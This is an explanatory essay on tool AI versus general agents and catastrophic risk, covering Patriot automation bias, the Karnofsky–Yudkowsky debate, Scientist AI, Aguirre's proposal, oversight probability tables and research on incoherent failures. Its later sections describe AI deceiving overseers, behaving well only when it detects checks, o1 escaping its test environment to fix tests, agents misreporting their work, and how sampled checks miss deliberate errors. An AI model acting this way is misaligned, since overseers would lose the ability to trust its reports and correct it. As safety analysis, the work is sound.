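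Human approval was part of the process, but the crew had little basis for disagreeing with the system. They believed they might be the target, and most of what they knew about the approaching object came from the system that had misidentified it. Even an alert person would have found it hard to catch the error in the time available. The shortage of independent information contributed to the crew's failure to catch it, and automation bias may have too.

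The US Defense Science Board's 2005 summary, *Patriot System Performance*, described the system's operation as largely automatic. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Two shootings in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005% per flight, and an office assistant with that error rate would be considered very reliable.

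The rate is very different for someone about to fire, who needs to know what share of engaged targets are friendly. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft during the campaign, so nearly one in five of their 11 targets was friendly. A high share of false alarms is common when the danger is rare.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. In the Tornado's case, a short delay would probably have saved the crew. But the same delay could get the battery's own soldiers killed if the object really were a missile, so always waiting is not safe either. Better identification signals and a second source of information would help with both risks, because operators could reject a false target without delaying their response to a real one.

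## Tool AI, general agents and catastrophic risk

The Patriot crews could refuse a launch but had little basis for doing so. For more than a decade, researchers have debated whether a similar arrangement, in which an AI proposes and a person decides, could prevent a catastrophe if the AI were far more capable. Catastrophe here means mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

The debate often merges the distinction between narrow and broad systems with the one between tools and agents. A broad system attempts more kinds of task than a narrow one. A tool returns information or proposals and leaves the action to a person, while an agent carries out actions itself.

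| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A head-scan classifier | A driverless taxi |
| **Broad** | A chat assistant that only returns text | A coding agent that edits files and runs commands |

Making a system narrower doesn't return decisions to people. A driverless taxi does only one job, but nobody approves its turns. Taking away a system's power to act also doesn't make its output easier to check, because a chat assistant that needs a person to carry out its advice will still attempt almost any task.

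### The debate over tools

The best-known case for tool AI is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky's assessment of a small AI research organisation for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute hoped to specify goals so well matched to human wishes that a superhuman AI could safely pursue them. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

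Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow, change or ignore. He described tools and agents as two short programs with the same first step, calculating which action would best achieve some aim given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default because nearly all the software he knew of could run that way.

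Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps, is narrow, but he wanted a tool that could advise on any subject, including how to build a safe agent. His argument is about whether the AI or its user acts, and it gives no reason to prefer narrow systems to broad ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that "show the user the plan" is easy to say in English and hard to turn into a safe program. A plan may rest on billions of calculations, so the AI needs a criterion for choosing what to tell the user. If the criterion is how happy the user is, the AI may find ways to please them that have nothing to do with a good plan. If it is how well things turn out by the AI's own measure, a false explanation that gets the user to adopt the AI's preferred plan could score best. A tool's designers would therefore face much the same problem as an agent's, defining what people want precisely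 enough that a powerful search doesn't find a harmful way to provide it.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that tools will be less intelligent than agents as well as less useful. An agent can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a question. An agent that chooses each of 100 drug experiments based on earlier results will usually learn more than a model given the results of 100 experiments that someone chose in advance. An agent can also decline to act, which makes it equivalent to a tool, so the best agent should never perform worse than the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance rather than safety.

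Karnofsky had partly anticipated this objection. The tool he described could recommend collecting more data, and people could let it take particular steps without approval once they had seen those steps work as intended. But a tool that takes enough steps without approval is an agent, and many Claude Code users have made that change by turning off permission prompts.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether very capable AI had to be a single system. He proposed that many specialised services could together do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. Developers would improve and test each service separately from its everyday use, so no service would need to modify itself.

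His main example was translation. A translation system benefits from knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is narrow and ends once it has turned one text into another. This complicates the choice between narrow, reliable systems and broad ones, because a system may need broad knowledge to do a narrow task reliably.

Drexler acknowledged that such services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. His picture of separate services has proved only partly accurate. Companies now sell general models that translate, write code and answer medical questions, and have turned these models into agents. But developers can still confine a general model to one bounded task, which is close to what he described.

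### Two proposals from 2025

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into the ability to act on the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. A driverless car has goals and can act, but it knows little beyond driving. They think developers might operate narrow agents like this safely, though they warn that several could collude.

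"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes Scientist AI, a design that keeps the broad intelligence, removes the goals and limits the system's actions to calculating probabilities. One component generates possible explanations of the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Another combines the explanations to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

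Suppose two explanations fit a chemical plant's records equally well. One implies a 20% chance that a new procedure will cause an explosion, and the other implies no risk. Scientist AI should report a 10% chance, the average of the two. A model that accepted only the second explanation would report zero, and the overseer would have no reason to look further. If the design works, Scientist AI will show when its answers are uncertain, which the general agents in the Princeton study mostly failed to do.

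Scientist AI is also meant to separate what is true from what people write. A language model may repeat a common falsehood because it has learned to predict text well. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to treat a written statement as evidence that someone wrote it, and to estimate separately whether it is true.

The proposal would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above some threshold. A broad tool would then do the job of the person who now clicks through permission prompts. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent might find ways around it.

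A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out each answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the system as a guardrail against this, but they accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. As of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems, with models much smaller than the leading ones.

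LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI under Bengio's leadership, has since announced a paper setting out a mathematical case that an AI could make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. The project has yet to show that a full-scale system behaves as the mathematical argument predicts.

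Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a similar division into autonomy, generality and intelligence, but relies more on law than on a new design. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more careful management. He would prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until people understand how to control them.

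To enforce this, Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if nobody could prove negligence. They could escape this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. He argues that the limits would leave plenty of room for specialised AI, since AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4.

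Aguirre admits that autonomy, generality and intelligence are hard to keep apart. Improving one a great deal tends to improve the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Restricting a system to one subject also does little to prevent catastrophe if that subject is how viruses spread and kill, and Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter licensing even if it is narrow and passive.

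Aguirre's proposal has gained supporters, but companies have continued to develop general agents, and no government has adopted his computing limits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

### The argument for narrow tools

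The case for relying on narrow tools instead of general agents has three premises:

1. People decide whether to act on what a tool tells them.
2. They can judge a narrow tool's output, because it is limited in form and subject.
3. Organisations that use narrow tools can compete with those that use general agents.

If all three are true, an AI error can't cause a catastrophe without a person's approval, that person is in a good position to refuse, and nobody has a strong reason to abandon the arrangement. Using a tool instead of an agent is supposed to keep the decision with people, and keeping the tool narrow is supposed to make its output easier to judge, but neither makes an organisation more competitive.

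People who use a tool AI may make the final decision in name only. Gwern notes that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and the trial of permission prompts suggests that an approval can mean little. A tool can also influence events through its users. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but so many drivers follow its directions that it can change traffic across a city.

Drexler offers a partial answer to the worry that a capable tool would manipulate its users. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client follows it, and an honest description gives a 50% chance that they will. If developers train the system to maximise results, honest advice has an expected score of 5. Exaggerating the benefits until the client is 90% likely to agree raises that to 9. If developers instead score the system only on what would happen if the client followed the plan, the expected score is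 10 either way, so exaggeration brings no gain.

This removes one reason to mislead people, but it doesn't make them more attentive. Drexler also concedes that companies competing for users may prefer systems that give appealing advice, even if that advice is worse. The premise is most plausible for slow, important decisions in which several people examine a proposal, and least plausible for a stream of routine approvals.

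An AI's output can be impossible to judge even when the answer is short and the task is narrow. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gives a DNA sequence and predicts that the sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

However, researchers can make the protein and test it in cells and animals before giving it to a patient, so nobody has to judge it by reading. A narrow output is often suited to such tests because people know what it is supposed to do. Testing works well for medicines and engineering designs, which people can try out on a small scale, but poorly for a decision such as whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, which nobody can rehearse once the aircraft is on the radar. It also gives no protection against a user who wants to cause harm, since someone trying to make a dangerous virus would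 want to test the output too.

Gwern's economic objection to tool AI concerns whether it can survive competition, and it begins with speed. If a person's approval takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. In general, if approval takes a share h of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h. As AI gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time, so the advantage of removing the person grows.

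People may also stop improving an AI's results. In "advanced chess", players work with chess programs, and for some years they improved the results by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Others argue that tools tend to become agents even when nobody intends to build one. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan a tool can find for its user may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since the AI is one of the user's most effective resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

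Drexler replies that speed matters most in what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions take longer, and an AI that could make them well could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can also approve a fast response in advance, as governments do with nuclear strategy. But tactical systems can cause catastrophes too, and if people approve a response in advance, nobody checks whether it suits the situation that arises.

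In response to the race for power, Karnofsky argued that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent for their own advantage would probably also ignore theories of safe design. He concluded that society needs security measures to stop such people. Aguirre also wants to change the incentives, through limits and liability rules, instead of assuming that they already favour tools.

The premise about competition has held up worst as a prediction. Companies sell agents because customers want finished work, and many customers remove the approvals that slow the agents down. Narrow tools could still be safer, but this makes them unlikely to outsell agents unless laws, insurers or customers make agents more expensive to use.

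### Whether unreliable agents fail before they do much harm

If companies build general agents anyway, the agents' mistakes may provide some protection. A plan to seize resources or escape human control would probably take many steps, and an unreliable agent would likely get at least one wrong. If every step has to be right, and failures are independent and go uncorrected, an agent that gets each step right with probability p will complete a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ.

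| Chance of getting each step right | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would probably fail at a 50-step plan, but one that gets 99.9% right would probably succeed. The same improvements that make an agent useful to customers therefore remove the protection that its unreliability provided.

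Visible mistakes also serve as a warning. People are less likely to give an agent control of a bank or a power station if it regularly fails at small jobs. A clumsy attempt at something harmful could reveal a dangerous goal while people can still respond. Karnofsky thought the plan to design a perfect agent in advance lacked this feedback.

The calculation is too reassuring, though, because agents can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent that errs on 5% of steps corrects 90% of its errors, its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to 78%. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness. But models now complete many tasks that take people hours, which would be very hard if every early mistake ruined the task.

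An agent may also get more than one try. Let s be the chance that a try succeeds, and d the chance that overseers notice a failed try and shut the agent down for good. If the agent can keep trying until it succeeds or is shut down, the chance that it eventually succeeds is s / (s + (1 − s) × d). The table gives this chance for a 50-step plan.

| Chance of getting each step right | Overseers catch 5% of failed tries | Overseers catch 20% | Overseers catch 50% |
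|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 29% | 14% |
| 99% | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 99.9% | Over 99% | 99% | 97% |

An unreliable agent fails often, but this helps overseers only if they catch the failures. The least reliable agent succeeds 14% of the time if overseers catch half of its failed tries, and 63% of the time if they catch one in twenty. Even attentive overseers make little difference with the most reliable agent, because it usually succeeds before they have seen any failure. The calculation assumes that agents never learn from failed tries and that overseers never interrupt a successful one, and neither assumption would hold in real cases.

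Some disasters don't require a long plan. If a single wrong action can do enormous harm, as with a missile launch, unreliability itself is the danger. An agent that gets 95% of its actions right has a 92% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 actions. Most mistakes would be harmless, but an agent that errs more often is more likely to make a harmful one.

People may also get used to small failures. In the diagram experiment described earlier, participants only slightly reduced their bids for an AI's help after seeing it fail more often. Seeing tests fail made programmers more alert to silent defects only briefly, if at all. After a year of harmless mistakes, an overseer could easily dismiss the first sign of a dangerous goal as another harmless mistake.

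Unreliability therefore gives some protection against long harmful plans, but none against sudden accidents. An agent that is both broad and reliable is the most able to carry out a long plan, yet the usual comparison between broad, unreliable AI and narrow, reliable AI leaves it out.

### Limited ability and incoherent failures

For now, limits on what AI can do seem to provide much of the protection against catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it did not think Anthropic's report could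 confidently rule out misalignment.

If limited ability is the main protection, today's low risk is little evidence of how well people could oversee a more capable model. Unreliability also gives much less protection than inability if the model can keep trying, since a model that usually fails at a dangerous plan may still occasionally carry it out.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks what kind of failure to expect as models improve. A model might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might behave incoherently and pursue no goal for long. To distinguish the two, the researchers gave models the same task many times and split their errors into bias, which is the same on every try, and variance, which changes from one try to the next. They defined incoherence as:

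incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 120 has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. A model that answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half is right on average, so its incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested models on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent on some tasks and less coherent on others, so making models bigger did not reliably reduce incoherence. The researchers inferred that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

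Critics object that this conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, or random error, so it can rise while a model becomes more dependable. If bias² falls from 60 to 2 and variance falls from 40 to 6, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. Wrong answers to science questions are also weak evidence about whether a model has goals, since a person can make careless mistakes in an exam and still pursue an ambition for years.

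The distinction is useful for oversight even if the prediction is wrong. Repeating a task exposes only the errors that vary between tries, as with the questions in Humanity's First Exam, though systematic errors are easier to predict once someone has found them. Industrial accidents can be catastrophic, so a future of incoherent failures would not necessarily be safe.

### When errors are not accidents

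An AI could also give a wrong output because misleading its overseer serves a goal it acquired in training. This doesn't require anything like human malice. If people reward whatever looks right to them, training can favour outputs that look right even when they are wrong.

Most methods of checking rely on errors being accidental, and so unrelated to whether the work is checked. When analysts redo 300 of 10,000 summaries, they can estimate the error rate in the other 9,700 because accidental errors should be about as common in both groups. If a system behaves well only when it detects signs of a check, the sample no longer represents the rest. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

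A sample is a poor way to find a rare deliberate error, even if the system can't detect the sampling. If only one of the 10,000 summaries is deliberately false, a 3% sample has a 97% chance of missing it. The analysts could then find no errors and conclude that the system is safe.

Experience can mislead overseers. They learn where a system usually fails and concentrate their checks there, which works if future errors resemble past ones. A deceptive system could do the most harm where overseers have learned to trust it. Planting errors to test overseers has a similar limitation, because it tests whether they notice the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

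Overseers would also struggle to tell deception from an honest mistake. Besides agents' misleading accounts of their own work, Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that misreport what other software returned, or invent software that doesn't exist. Such a false report may be an accident, so it doesn't prove that the agent has a hidden goal. But an overseer who treats every false report as an accident will correct the report without asking why the agent wrote it.

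A head-scan classifier has little opportunity to deceive anyone because it has no information about its overseers and can only mark regions and give a probability. A general agent may have information about how people oversee AI, access to its overseers' messages and many ways to complete a task. Deception is therefore one danger that breadth clearly increases, especially when the system can act as well as advise. Scientist AI is an attempt to keep the broad knowledge while removing any goal that deception could serve.

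Unreliability could make a deceptive agent easier to catch, because the agent has to keep its account consistent across many actions and frequent mistakes make that harder. This helps the overseer only if someone investigates an inconsistency that reveals deception, which is less likely when the agent's ordinary errors produce several inconsistencies a day.
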